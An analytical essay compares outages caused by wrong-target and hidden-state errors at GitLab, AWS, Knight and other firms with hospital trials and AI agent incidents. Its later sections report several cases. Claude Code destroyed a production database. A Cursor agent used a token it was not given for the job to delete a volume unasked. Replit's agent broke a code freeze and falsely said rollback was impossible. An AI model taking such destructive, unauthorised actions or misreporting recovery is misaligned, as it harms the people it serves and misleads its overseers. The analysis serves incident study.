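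In an invented example, two companies each run 200,000 commands a year and have 20 outages, 10 of which involve hidden state. At each company, 8 of those 10 follow a command that someone ran without checking the relevant state. The other 2 follow a check that was out of date or covered the wrong thing, as happened with DynamoDB.

| Invented figures for one year | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
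| Commands | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Commands run without a check | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Outages | 20 | 20 |
| Outages involving hidden state | 10 | 10 |
| Share of outages involving hidden state | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a hidden-state outage after an unchecked command | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 125 |
| Chance of a hidden-state outage after a checked command | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 99,500 |

Hidden state accounts for half the outages at each company, but an unchecked command is 100 times as likely to cause a hidden-state outage at Company B as at Company A. Perhaps Company A skips the check mostly for safe, repetitive jobs, while Company B skips it only in emergencies.

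In probability notation, let U mean that someone ran a command without a check, and O that the command led to a hidden-state outage. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(O | U) = P(U | O) × P(O) / P(U)

The left side is the chance of an outage after an unchecked command. On the right, P(U | O) is the share of hidden-state outages that followed an unchecked command, which is 0.8 at both companies. P(O), the chance that any given command leads to a hidden-state outage, is 10 in 200,000 at both. The companies differ only in P(U), the share of all commands that people run without a check, which is 0.5 at Company A and 0.005 at Company B. Good postmortems might be enough to estimate P(U | O), but estimating P(O) and P(U) requires a record of ordinary commands. The formula does not use the 50% share of outages.

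The difference affects how useful a check is. Suppose checking would make the unchecked commands as safe as the checked ones. Company A would then need about 16,700 extra checks to prevent one outage, and Company B about 125. At 30 seconds per check, that is about 139 hours for Company A and about an hour for Company B. Even 139 hours of staff time would cost far less than Knight lost, but it might not be worth spending to avoid a brief slowdown.

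Facebook's records contain a real example of the same effect, with devices instead of commands. In 2017, rack switches, which connect the servers in a single rack, caused nearly as many network incidents as the core devices that carry traffic for a whole data centre. But Facebook had only eight core devices in each data centre and a switch in every rack. Meza divided the incidents by the number of devices and found fewer than one incident a year for every 100 rack switches, a lower rate than for the core devices.

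Meza could do this because Facebook knew how many devices it had. To do the same for unchecked commands, a company would have to record the commands that caused no trouble and note whether anyone had checked the state first. Its command logs may already contain some of this, but they don't show what an engineer read on another screen or asked a colleague.

Even with such records, comparing checked and unchecked commands could be misleading. People are more likely to check before a command that worries them, so the checked commands may be more dangerous. Checking could then look useless, or even harmful, even if it prevented many outages. A fairer test would compare similar commands, for example by requiring a check for a random half of the server removals in a year and counting the mistakes in each half. Since outages are rare, the company would probably also have to count the wrong commands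 that people caught in time.

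## Which safeguards catch these errors?

None of the companies in these cases appears to have published a trial like the one just described, in which engineers would have to check a random half of their server removals. The closest experiments took place in a university computing laboratory and in hospitals. Companies more often choose their safeguards by asking what would have prevented one past outage.

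### What GitLab, AWS and the SEC called for

GitLab listed 15 follow-up tasks. Only one, a clearer command prompt, would have helped the engineer see which server he was on. Most of the others concerned recovery. GitLab began taking snapshots of its production databases every hour instead of every 24 hours, which would have cut the loss from about six hours of changes to one at most. It also planned to test automatically whether its backups could be restored, and to make someone responsible for the safety of its data.

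A restore test matters because a backup job can finish normally and still produce nothing useful. The tape may have recorded no data, or someone may have given the job the wrong list of machines, as Haubert pointed out. GitLab also set up a public page showing the state of its backups, which this time let everyone see a serious gap. When the postmortem appeared, the newest pg_dump backup on that page was three days old, because GitLab ran the job on a secondary and was still rebuilding one.

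AWS changed its removal tool to block removals that would leave capacity below a set minimum, and to remove servers more slowly so that people have time to notice other mistakes. Someone could still remove the wrong servers, as long as enough remained. AWS also began checking its other operational tools for similar gaps and changed the status page's console to run in several regions.

The SEC found that Knight could have caught the problem by retesting Power Peg in 2005, having a second technician review the installation in 2012, or including the 97 emails in its monitoring. Once the trading started, Knight needed automatic limits and clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls.

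The SEC also criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to earlier incidents. After losing money on test data in 2011, Knight made changes to prevent a recurrence but did not consider more broadly how to stop erroneous orders from any system. GitLab could have made the same mistake by changing only its shell prompt.

### Is easy recovery better than banning commands?

GitLab chose to help its engineers recover quickly from mistakes rather than stop them from running dangerous commands. Replacing `rm`, the standard deletion command, with a safer version would protect only against a mistaken `rm`, and a failing disk or a bug can destroy the same data. GitLab argued that quick recovery requires regular practice.

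This is a good argument for a company mainly worried about losing data. One working backup would have helped with any of those causes, and engineers sometimes need to empty a directory. A ban might also have failed to prevent the error, since emptying db2 was a normal part of the repair.

Knight's outage is a harder test, because Knight had no way to restore an earlier state. Each trade had a buyer or seller on the other side, so Knight could not cancel it alone. It could only offset the trades with new ones, at whatever prices it could get. Its own trading had already moved some of those prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume, according to the SEC. One attempted fix, going back to the old software, made the problem worse.

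An automatic limit would have helped much more. Nothing stopped SMARS when the 33 Account passed its $2 million limit. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions over 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, and at that pace the account would have reached its limit in less than a second. If a cut-off had taken a minute to work, the loss would have been around $10 million instead of $460 million. Trading was probably less even than this assumes, but the gap between those two losses is too large for that to matter much.

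Knight knew how to build such a cut-off, because one of its trading groups automatically shut down certain strategies when they lost too much. SMARS also capped the price of each order, but the cap did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 customer orders had.

A limit that trips too easily also blocks legitimate work. SMARS handled about 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares, so an oversensitive cut-off would have interrupted many legitimate orders. Such interruptions are easier to accept for trades than for file deletions, because a company can restore deleted files from a spare copy.

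Many operations fall between these two. Amazon could restart S3, but it took hours, and Atlassian needed up to two weeks to restore its customers' sites. Easy recovery is a reasonable main defence only if the company has measured how long recovery takes and can tolerate the wait.

### Seven safeguards and ten outages

The table below applies seven safeguards to the three main outages and seven comparison cases. The entries are judgements based on the published accounts, not findings by the companies or the SEC. "Stop" means the safeguard would probably have prevented the main damage, and "limit" means it would probably have reduced the damage or shortened the recovery. "Used" means the company already had some form of the safeguard and it did not help. A dash means little or no effect.

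The safeguards are:

- **Host label:** a clear display of the machine or environment that a command will act on.
- **Preview:** a list of the selected objects, with their names and types.
- **Floor:** a block on any step that would leave too little of something essential, such as servers, copies of data or network addresses.
- **Version comparison:** a check that every production server has the software and settings it should have.
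- **Staged rollout:** making a change in a small part of the system first.
- **Delayed deletion:** hiding or disabling something for a while before destroying it.
- **Tested backup:** a recent copy that staff have practised restoring at the necessary scale.

| Outage | Host label | Preview | Floor | Version comparison | Staged rollout | Delayed deletion | Tested backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
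| GitLab, 2017 | Stop | Stop | Stop | – | – | Limit | Limit |
| Amazon load balancing, 2012 | Stop | Stop | – | – | – | Limit | Limit |
| Cloudflare credential, March 2025 | Stop | Stop | – | Stop | – | Limit | – |
| Amazon S3, 2017 | – | Stop | Stop | – | Limit | – | – |
| Atlassian, 2022 | – | Stop | – | – | Used | Limit | Limit |
| Cloudflare R2 Gateway, February 2025 | – | Stop | Stop | – | – | – | – |
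| Cloudflare addresses, February 2026 | – | Stop | Limit | – | Limit | Limit | Limit |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | – | – | – | Stop | Used | – | – |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | – | – | – | – | Used | – | – |
| Amazon DynamoDB, October 2025 | – | – | Stop | – | – | Limit | – |

Previews stop the most outages in the table, seven, partly by definition, because a preview shows what a command will act on and therefore suits wrong-target and scope errors. It does nothing for the last three rows, where the targets were right. A preview also works only if someone reads it. Cloudflare's program was running by itself in February 2026, so another program would have had to judge whether the list was too long.

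A floor works even if nobody is paying attention. At GitLab, a rule that at least one complete copy of the database must remain would have blocked the deletion, whichever server the engineer thought he was using. But the rule has to be built into the tool that does the deleting. AWS could do this because its engineers removed servers through a dedicated tool. GitLab's engineer was deleting files directly on a server, and an ordinary deletion command doesn't check whether copies exist elsewhere. The "stop" in GitLab's row therefore assumes a deletion tool with that check, which GitLab did not have.

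Staged rollout has the worst record here. Knight, Atlassian and Google all started small, but their early stages didn't include the input that later caused the damage: orders with the old flag, the wrong kind of ID, or a policy with blank fields. This record doesn't show that staging is useless, because a rollout that catches a fault early usually causes no public outage, so a list of outages will contain mostly the rollouts that failed. Google could also have limited the damage by rolling out the policy change gradually, as it had done with the code.

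The table omits some useful safeguards. Knight's trading limit was a maximum, not a minimum. Rehearsing a full restart would have helped S3 more than any backup, because lost data was not the problem.

### Trying a change before users see it

All the judgements in the table rely on hindsight. For *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services*, Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues (2004) instead watched people make mistakes on a test system. They built an auction site modelled on eBay, with two web servers, five application servers and one database, and had simulated customers use it. They recruited 21 volunteers: 14 graduate students, five professional programmers and two members of their department's computing staff. The volunteers did maintenance jobs, such as adding a server, or tried to diagnose faults the researchers had introduced. A program recorded every command.

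In 43 experiments, the volunteers made 42 mistakes, including 24 configuration errors and 14 incorrect restarts of software. Nineteen of the mistakes immediately slowed or stopped the site. Experienced volunteers also made many mistakes, partly because the researchers gave them most of the hardest tasks.

Several of the mistakes resemble the outages described earlier. The web servers held two copies of the Apache software, and one volunteer changed the settings of one copy but started the other. Five people took the whole site offline by shutting down both web servers when they needed to keep one running. Another volunteer installed the database on the slower of two disks and never noticed.

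The researchers then built a system to test changes using real traffic. An engineer takes a server out of the live service and makes the change. The system sends it copies of real customer requests, either live or recorded, and compares the server's replies with those of a working server. If they match closely enough, the engineer puts the server back into service without altering its settings again.

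To test their system, the researchers scripted and replayed 40 of the 42 mistakes, and it caught 26. They assumed it would also have caught the two they could not replay, so they reported 28 out of 42, or two-thirds. They estimated, without running the experiment, that testing on a separate copy of the site would have caught only 17, because people can make new mistakes when they repeat the change on the live system.

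In another trial of the system, seven graduate students made nine mistakes in eight experiments, and testing caught six of them. One student failed the test repeatedly for 35 minutes, then gave up because the system showed that something was wrong but not what it was. The test protected users, but the upgrade was left unfinished.

In the replays, the system caught 22 of the 29 mistakes that had an immediate effect, but only 4 of the 11 that had created a latent condition. It caught those four only when the researchers tested two servers together. A server can therefore pass every test and still have a latent condition.

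This test would probably have missed the fault on Knight's eighth server. The technician never changed that server, so nobody would have had a reason to test it. If someone had, requests recorded before 1 August would presumably not have carried the flag, and the server would have handled them correctly. The test could also have missed GitLab's mistake. It shows whether a changed server works, but the engineer still has to take the right server out of service and type commands on it.

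### Wrong-patient orders

A doctor caring for several patients can enter a sensible prescription in the wrong patient's record, which is much like a wrong-target error. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to count these errors without relying on reports.

Adelman's team searched hospital records for *retract-and-reorder* events, in which a clinician enters an order for one patient, quickly cancels it, and then enters it for another. Under the current time limits, the clinician must cancel within 10 minutes and reorder within the next 10 (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*). Adelman's team checked 223 events and found that 170, or about 76%, were real wrong-patient orders. Using the measure, the team estimated that clinicians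 at four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009.

Unlike outage reports, the measure counts mistakes that did no harm, and the same records contain all the ordinary orders, so researchers can calculate an error rate. Its main gap is that it counts only mistakes the clinician noticed and corrected, so it misses orders that reached the wrong patient without anyone noticing.

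Adelman's team used the measure in a randomised trial from December 2010 to June 2011, with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group worked as usual. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes what the other two groups saw:

- The **verify** group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen, and clicked once to confirm.
- The **re-entry** group could not open the order screen until they had typed the patient's initials, gender and age.

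| Group | Odds of a retract-and-reorder event, compared with no prompt | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Re-entry | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.71 |

Because these events are rare, the odds are almost the same as the rate, so clicking to confirm reduced the errors by about 16%. Retyping reduced them by about 40%, which still left more than half. The trial cannot show whether the prompts were as effective against errors that nobody noticed.

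A smaller project had a similar result. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports that near misses fell by 35% in eight weeks after a Bronx hospital introduced a re-entry prompt. The hospital compared the periods before and after the prompt without randomising, so other changes could have contributed.

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that retyping added 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman's trial. If 90 in every 100,000 sessions contained a wrong-patient order, which is about the rate in a later trial, retyping would prevent about 36 of those errors. It would take about 183 hours across the 100,000 sessions, or roughly five hours of clinicians' time per error prevented. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different years and because clinicians would have caught most of these errors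 anyway.

Displaying a patient's photograph in the record takes no extra time when placing an order. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of more than 2.5 million orders, found significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the record showed a photograph. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of such errors in a children's hospital system. Neither study randomised which patients had photographs, so those patients may have differed in other ways. Still, these results are probably the nearest thing to evidence for GitLab's clearer prompt, which also keeps the target's identity visible without interrupting anyone.

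### One record at a time

An obvious remedy for confusing two open patient records is to allow only one open at a time. US safety guidance recommended this limit in 2016, partly because clinicians had described switching to another record to deal with an interruption and then placing an order without switching back. GitLab's engineer may have made the same mistake with two server sessions.

Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, tested the remedy by randomly limiting half of 3,356 clinicians to one open record and allowing the other half up to four. The limited group made wrong-patient errors in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions, and the other group in 88.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study also found no effect in the emergency department, inpatient wards or outpatient clinics.

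The result is weaker than the trial's size suggests. Clinicians allowed to open four records had only one open in 66% of their sessions, so the two groups worked the same way most of the time. The trial is good evidence that a limit of this kind does little in practice, but it doesn't show that having several records open is safe.

Some clinicians also got around the limit by using a colleague's login or giving orders aloud, according to *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026). The revised US guidance drops the recommendation. Engineers allowed only one open server session might find similar workarounds, especially during a repair like GitLab's, which required work on two servers.

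### Why "are you sure?" fails

If GitLab's engineer had been asked "Are you sure you want to delete this directory?", he would have answered yes, because he believed he was on db2, where deleting it was harmless. An engineer who really was on db2 would have given the same answer for the same reason.

In terms of probability, a warning sign is useful if it is more likely when something is wrong than when everything is fine. For an operator who is confident of the target,

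P(yes | wrong target) ≈ P(yes | right target) ≈ 1

Someone who is confident about the wrong target will answer yes to a yes/no confirmation prompt, so the answer gives no information about whether the target is right. The prompt can still catch a stray keystroke or make someone who already has doubts pause.

A prompt that displays facts is different because the facts don't depend on what the operator believes. On the wrong server, the prompt would have read "You are about to delete 300 GB on db1, the primary." On db2, the intended server, it would have named the secondary and an empty directory. The engineer would still have had to read it, and people who see the same prompt many times a day learn to click without reading. That may be why the verify prompt in Adelman's trial had only a modest effect, even though it displayed the patient's details.

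Retyping may work better because it makes people state what they believe. If GitLab's engineer had been required to type the name of the server he meant to change, he would probably have typed "db2", and the computer could have rejected it even if he hadn't noticed his mistake. This works only if he types the name from memory. If the prompt displays "db1" for him to copy, he may do so without thinking. The hospital trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from stating the patient's identity and how much from slowing down.

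Neither prompt in the trial was a bare "are you sure?", so the argument against that question is based on reasoning, not on measurements of it failing. A direct comparison with a prompt that gives the target's name and size would be useful.

A safeguard also has to provide facts that help catch the specific error. For example, a count of the selected objects would not have helped Atlassian, nor would the names of the servers have helped Knight.

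### From hospitals to servers

The hospital trials are most informative about wrong-target errors made by a person choosing between similar targets. They are little help with hidden-state errors, such as giving the right patient a drug without knowing that the patient is allergic to it. Retyping the patient's initials would not reveal the allergy.

The size of the effect may not carry over either. Clinicians place orders all day, so they have many chances to get used to a prompt. Engineers rarely delete production databases, and a prompt that appears only then might get more attention. On the other hand, details such as age and sex help a doctor tell patients apart, while names like "db1" and "db2" give an engineer no such help. A server prompt would probably need to add the server's role, how much data it holds and how many users are connected to it.

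A clinician often has minutes to cancel an order before anyone acts on it, but GitLab's engineer stopped the deletion within a second or two and still lost nearly all the data. Delaying deletions would give engineers a similar amount of time to cancel a mistake.

A company could adapt retract-and-reorder to its own command logs by searching for commands that someone ran on one server, reversed, and soon ran on another. Like the hospital version, this search would need interviews to confirm which events were real errors, and it would miss commands that nobody could reverse. The company would also need to adjust the time limits. In March 2025, Cloudflare's engineers installed a credential in the wrong environment at 22:30 and in production at 22:45, without cancelling the first installation, so a search using the hospital rules would not have found the error.

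Prompts of any kind also work only if a person is present for each action. Atlassian's script deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes, about one every 1.6 seconds. Nobody could have read a separate prompt for each site at that pace, and an engineer who had to approve them all would soon have looked for a way to skip the prompts. A more realistic safeguard for a script is a single preview of the whole list before it starts, combined with a limit that the script can't override.

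## Have AI agents made the same errors?

Atlassian's script deleted sites too quickly for anyone to confirm each one, but its engineers had at least set the list of IDs beforehand. An AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, chooses its commands while it works on a task, reading the output of each one before producing the next. People now let agents clean up servers and change databases, and several people have lost production data as a result.

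The two sorting questions are about what the operator meant and believed. An agent incident has two possible operators, the person who set the task and the agent that ran the command, and they may have different information. A person can say afterwards what they had in mind, but for an agent, "belief" here means only the assumptions implicit in its commands and earlier output.

### DataTalks.Club, 26 February 2026

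DataTalks.Club runs free online courses in data and software engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, founder Alexey Grigorev describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the system behind those courses while helping him move a different website to AWS.

They were using Terraform, a program that builds cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a list of the real servers, networks and databases it manages. `terraform plan` compares the description with what exists and shows what would change, `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state file. The `terraform destroy` command doesn't include the name of any server or database, so the state file is its selector.

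Grigorev's post and an interview with him, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, give this sequence:

1. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev added the new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. Claude Code advised him to keep them separate.
2. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated nothing as existing and planned to create about a hundred resources, where he expected five or six. He stopped the process, but it had already created some duplicates.
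3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone and show him the list first. The agent began deleting them through AWS's command-line tool.
4. Meanwhile he copied the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the duplicates with the originals. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the production one. Grigorev did not notice.
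5. The agent then turned to `terraform destroy`. Its output argued that Terraform had created the resources, so deleting them through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev thought this made sense.

The command deleted the production database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the network, the load balancers and the machines that ran the site. It also deleted the automatic snapshots that Grigorev had been counting on, because AWS removes those together with the database. He paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS's staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own account. They restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

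This is a wrong-target error by the first sorting question, because deleting the duplicates would have done no harm and the command hit production. But the agent was in the right folder and using the right AWS account, so displaying either more clearly would not have helped. Its false belief was about the contents of a file, which had changed shortly before the command ran. That also makes this the closest match to a hidden-state error among the well-documented agent cases. The most similar human case is Cambridge's restore procedure, whose default target had changed without anyone noticing.

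Short retellings of the incident tend to leave out how the state file made the deletion dangerous. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) calls the file "stale". It was older than the file it replaced, but dangerous because its list of production resources was still accurate. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake created the duplicates, but if the laptop's own state file had been in place, `terraform destroy` would have deleted only resources from the failed attempt. The deletion became dangerous when Grigorev tried to correct the setup mistake, much as Knight spread its fault by going back to the old software.

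The case passes the one-check test, but only if the person checking reads carefully. A preview had already limited the damage once that evening, when Grigorev saw a hundred new resources that made no sense to him. Terraform normally prints a similar list before it destroys anything and waits for someone to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips that wait, and he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips its own requests for permission. The second list might also have been harder to read. The duplicates came from the same description as the production resources, so many would have had the same names in Terraform. Grigorev would have had to notice that the list was too complete to have come from a process he had interrupted, or look up how old the database was.

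Grigorev blames himself rather than the agent. He told Rootly that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run the command, because he knew exactly what it would do. His two accounts differ on how much he agreed to. In the post, he says he did not stop the agent, while in the interview he says he liked the suggestion and approved it. In both accounts, he knew what the file meant but did not know it had been moved. The agent's record of the session included the step that moved it. GitLab's engineer had nobody to share the work with in this way, so the information was not split between two parties.

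Most of Grigorev's fixes resemble GitLab's. He made backups that Terraform does not control, and a nightly job now restores one and runs a query on it. He also turned on deletion protection and moved the state file to shared storage. At the time of his post, he had stopped letting agents run any Terraform commands.

### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental companies. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how an AI agent deleted the company's production data in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April.

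The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While doing a routine task in staging, it ran into a credential that did not match. It looked for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to tell Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, to delete a *volume*, or virtual disk, that held the production database.

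Two things went wrong here, and retellings often merge them. The first was that the agent misused the token, which PocketOS had created for adding and removing web domains. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and using the token to delete the volume would have been unauthorised even if the volume had held only test data.

The other was the target, and the evidence for that is much thinner. The only sign that the agent was targeting a staging volume is text it generated afterwards, in which it claimed to have guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The command contained a volume ID but no environment. According to a reply in a Railway forum thread, *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, a volume is separate from its instances in each environment. One ID might therefore have covered both staging and production, which would make this a scope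 error. If the ID belonged to production alone, it was a wrong-target error. Either way, checking which service was using the volume would probably have revealed the danger.

A preview would have corrected the mistaken target if the agent had responded to it, while a token without permission to delete volumes would have blocked the deletion whatever the agent intended to delete. Crane complains that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, though he admits that this option was not obvious when creating a token. Those limits restrict where a token works but not what it can do there, so if PocketOS needed the token for its live domains, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete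 the production volume.

At first Crane thought he had lost three months of data. Railway kept a volume's backups in the same volume, so the newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, rental customers were arriving to collect cars, and there was no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

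Railway recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. He does not say which copy Railway used. The company keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up their own, and he says the deletion had only made the regular backups look unavailable. Crane published his post before the recovery, so anyone relying on it alone would think the loss was permanent.

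Railway already waited 48 hours before carrying out deletions made through its website, so users could change their minds, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

### What a "confession" can show

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it produced a list of rules it had broken. Crane treats this list as the agent's testimony, "on the record, in writing", but it is much weaker evidence than testimony. A language model generates an answer from the conversation so far, which by then included the instructions, the deletion and a request to explain it. A remorseful list of broken rules is a likely response to that conversation, whether or not the agent made anything like a guess about staging before it ran the command.

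Parts of the confession can be checked, since Crane knows whether he asked for a deletion and the session log should show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation. The agent's claim that it broke a rule looks doubtful. The rule, as quoted in the confession, forbids destructive *git* commands, meaning commands to the program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally apply.

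Agents' statements about their own damage are also unreliable in general. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied public reports of agents that misused files. Where a report described the agent's reaction, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had happened, 21% acknowledged the harm and apologised, and 11% made false claims, such as inventing recovery steps. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, labelled 86 failures of coding agents "deception", but they note that the word describes the output, not any intention behind it.

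Text that an agent produces before a command is somewhat better evidence of why it acted than an explanation it gives afterward. At DataTalks.Club, the agent argued for `terraform destroy` before the damage, so the outcome could not have shaped its argument. The argument may still not reflect what led the model to produce the command, but it does show what the agent told the person who could have stopped it, which is often more useful to know.

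### Replit, July 2025

The best-known early case is the one that least resembles a wrong-target or hidden-state error. Replit is a service that lets people build software by instructing an agent. In July 2025 the founder of SaaStr, a business community, reported that Replit's agent had deleted his application's production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, and that it ran several consequential commands without asking for approval of each.

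There is no sign in these studies' accounts that the agent meant to change a different database or was mistaken about the state of this one. The freeze prohibited the changes, so a correct hostname or an up-to-date list of tables would not have made them acceptable. Reason distinguished errors from violations, and this looks more like a violation, although he used that term for people who knowingly break a rule. The incident should not count as a wrong-target or hidden-state error unless better evidence appears.

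The agent's next error, a false statement about the state of the system, was closer to the pattern. Kaya and colleagues recount that the agent told the founder a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback then restored the data. If he had believed the agent, a recoverable loss could have become permanent.

### When the settings already point at production

At DataTalks.Club the selector changed during the work, but in other cases it was wrong from the start. Prisma, a company that makes database software, describes a user who asked an agent to change one field in a database's structure and lost 87 tables. The project's `.env` file, which holds settings such as the database address, pointed at production, and the tool did not check. Assuming the user meant to work on a development copy, where dropping and rebuilding tables is routine, this was a wrong-target error. As with the environment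 variable that Cloudflare later added to Wrangler, someone reading the command would not have seen its target.

Prisma also points out that when a database tool refuses to run a destructive command unattended, its error message often names the option that overrides the refusal, such as `--force` or `--accept-data-loss`. A person may read that as a reason to stop and think, but the message can work as an instruction to an agent to add the option, because an agent's next command depends heavily on the text it has just read. Prisma has a commercial interest in safer database tools, but anyone can check the wording of the messages.

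A more recent case may be the clearest wrong-target error. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reported on 30 July that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database, and that backups saved only part of the data. If the report is accurate, the agent made the same error as in the GitLab outage. The confession in the headline is generated text, like the one at PocketOS, so the environment settings and the command log would be better evidence of what happened.

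The people who set up a test can also get its boundary wrong. On the same day, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In such an evaluation, the model's task is to attack an assigned target, which does no harm if the target is a simulation. The staff who ran the tests made a wrong-target error, since they evidently believed that the models could reach only test systems. Whether the models also made one depends on whether their output treated the organisations as part of the exercise.

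An agent deleting data does not by itself show that it made one of these errors. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season. The agent could have chosen the wrong target, followed a bad plan or taken an instruction too literally.

### Three collections of incidents

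All these cases became known because somebody wrote about a dramatic loss. Three research groups published larger collections in 2026, each with its own way of finding cases.

| | Agent Incident Registry | Filesystem study | Coding-assistant study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Kumar and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | Al Hasan and Biswas |
| Where they looked | 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press and court records | GitHub issues (205 of the reports), social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database | 16,586 GitHub issues from 13 projects |
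| What they kept | 487 records, disclosed from 2022 to 2026 | 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, of which 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack | 547 confirmed safety failures |
| Nearest codes | "Tool misuse", "no-adversary autonomous action" | "Wrong scope" (50 reports), "wrong goal" (76) | "Contextual forgetting" (89 failures), "environment hallucination" (1) |

None of the codes in the table stands for a wrong target or an unchecked state. The closest is "wrong scope", which Zhong and colleagues use when a model understands the task but goes beyond it. For example, one agent was asked to delete only the files it had created but deleted all the project's code, which is a scope error in the sense used here. But "wrong scope" also covers an agent that searched a user's whole home directory for a file in one project, which may have done no damage.

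In the same study, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", but the command line reads an unprotected tilde as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that. This is one of the study's clearest wrong-target errors, but the researchers cite it as an example of "incorrect tool use" rather than wrong scope. They found incorrect tool use in 27 reports and wrong scope in 50, about 17% of the 290. Because the labels divide errors this way, the 17% doesn't measure the share of wrong-target or scope errors.

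Hidden-state errors are even harder to find in the codes. Al Hasan and Biswas illustrate "contextual forgetting" with an agent that relied on an eight-day-old document and tried to overwrite a working production environment, which is very like a hidden-state error. But their definition covers losing track of the workspace and overriding constraints set earlier in the session, so it also includes agents that had the right information and stopped using it. An agent that never checked the current state might instead appear among the 134 "destructive operations".

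The registry's codes come mostly from security work. The DataTalks.Club incident would probably be coded as tool misuse and the PocketOS incident as abuse of identity and privileges, but neither code shows whether the agent acted on the wrong target. The registry separately groups 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. Most wrong-target and hidden-state errors should be in that group, which also includes unrequested publication, failures of self-driving machines and many other problems.

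Data was recovered less often in the larger collections than in the famous cases. DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and Replit's customer all got their data back, each time from a copy that the agent could not reach. Among the filesystem reports that gave the outcome, the harm was unrecoverable in 40%, with all the data lost in 23% and part of it in 17%. Many of these agents were working on someone's own computer, where no hosting company held a spare copy.

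### Why the collections give no failure rate

None of the three studies recorded the commands that caused no trouble, so their data can't be used to calculate what share of agents' commands fail. The 547 failures are about 3% of the 16,586 issues people filed, not of the commands agents ran. Outage reports have the same gap, so they can't be used to judge how risky an unchecked command is. Kumar and colleagues state that none of the counts in their registry is an estimate of how often agents fail.

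How the researchers found their cases also affects the figures. One security researcher's site supplied 75 of the 336 records in the registry's main analysis, which covers generative systems that took an action. Real harm occurred in 24% of the 336 records, but in 31% when that site is excluded and 40% when the ten largest sources are excluded. The registry's makers also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. For the coding-assistant study, three language models cut 16,586 issues to 789 before anyone reviewed them by hand, so any failures the models missed are absent from the results. In the filesystem study, an agent labeled the reports and the researchers reviewed the labels. Both studies drew on GitHub issues about Claude Code, and nobody has removed the overlap, so their totals can't be added together.

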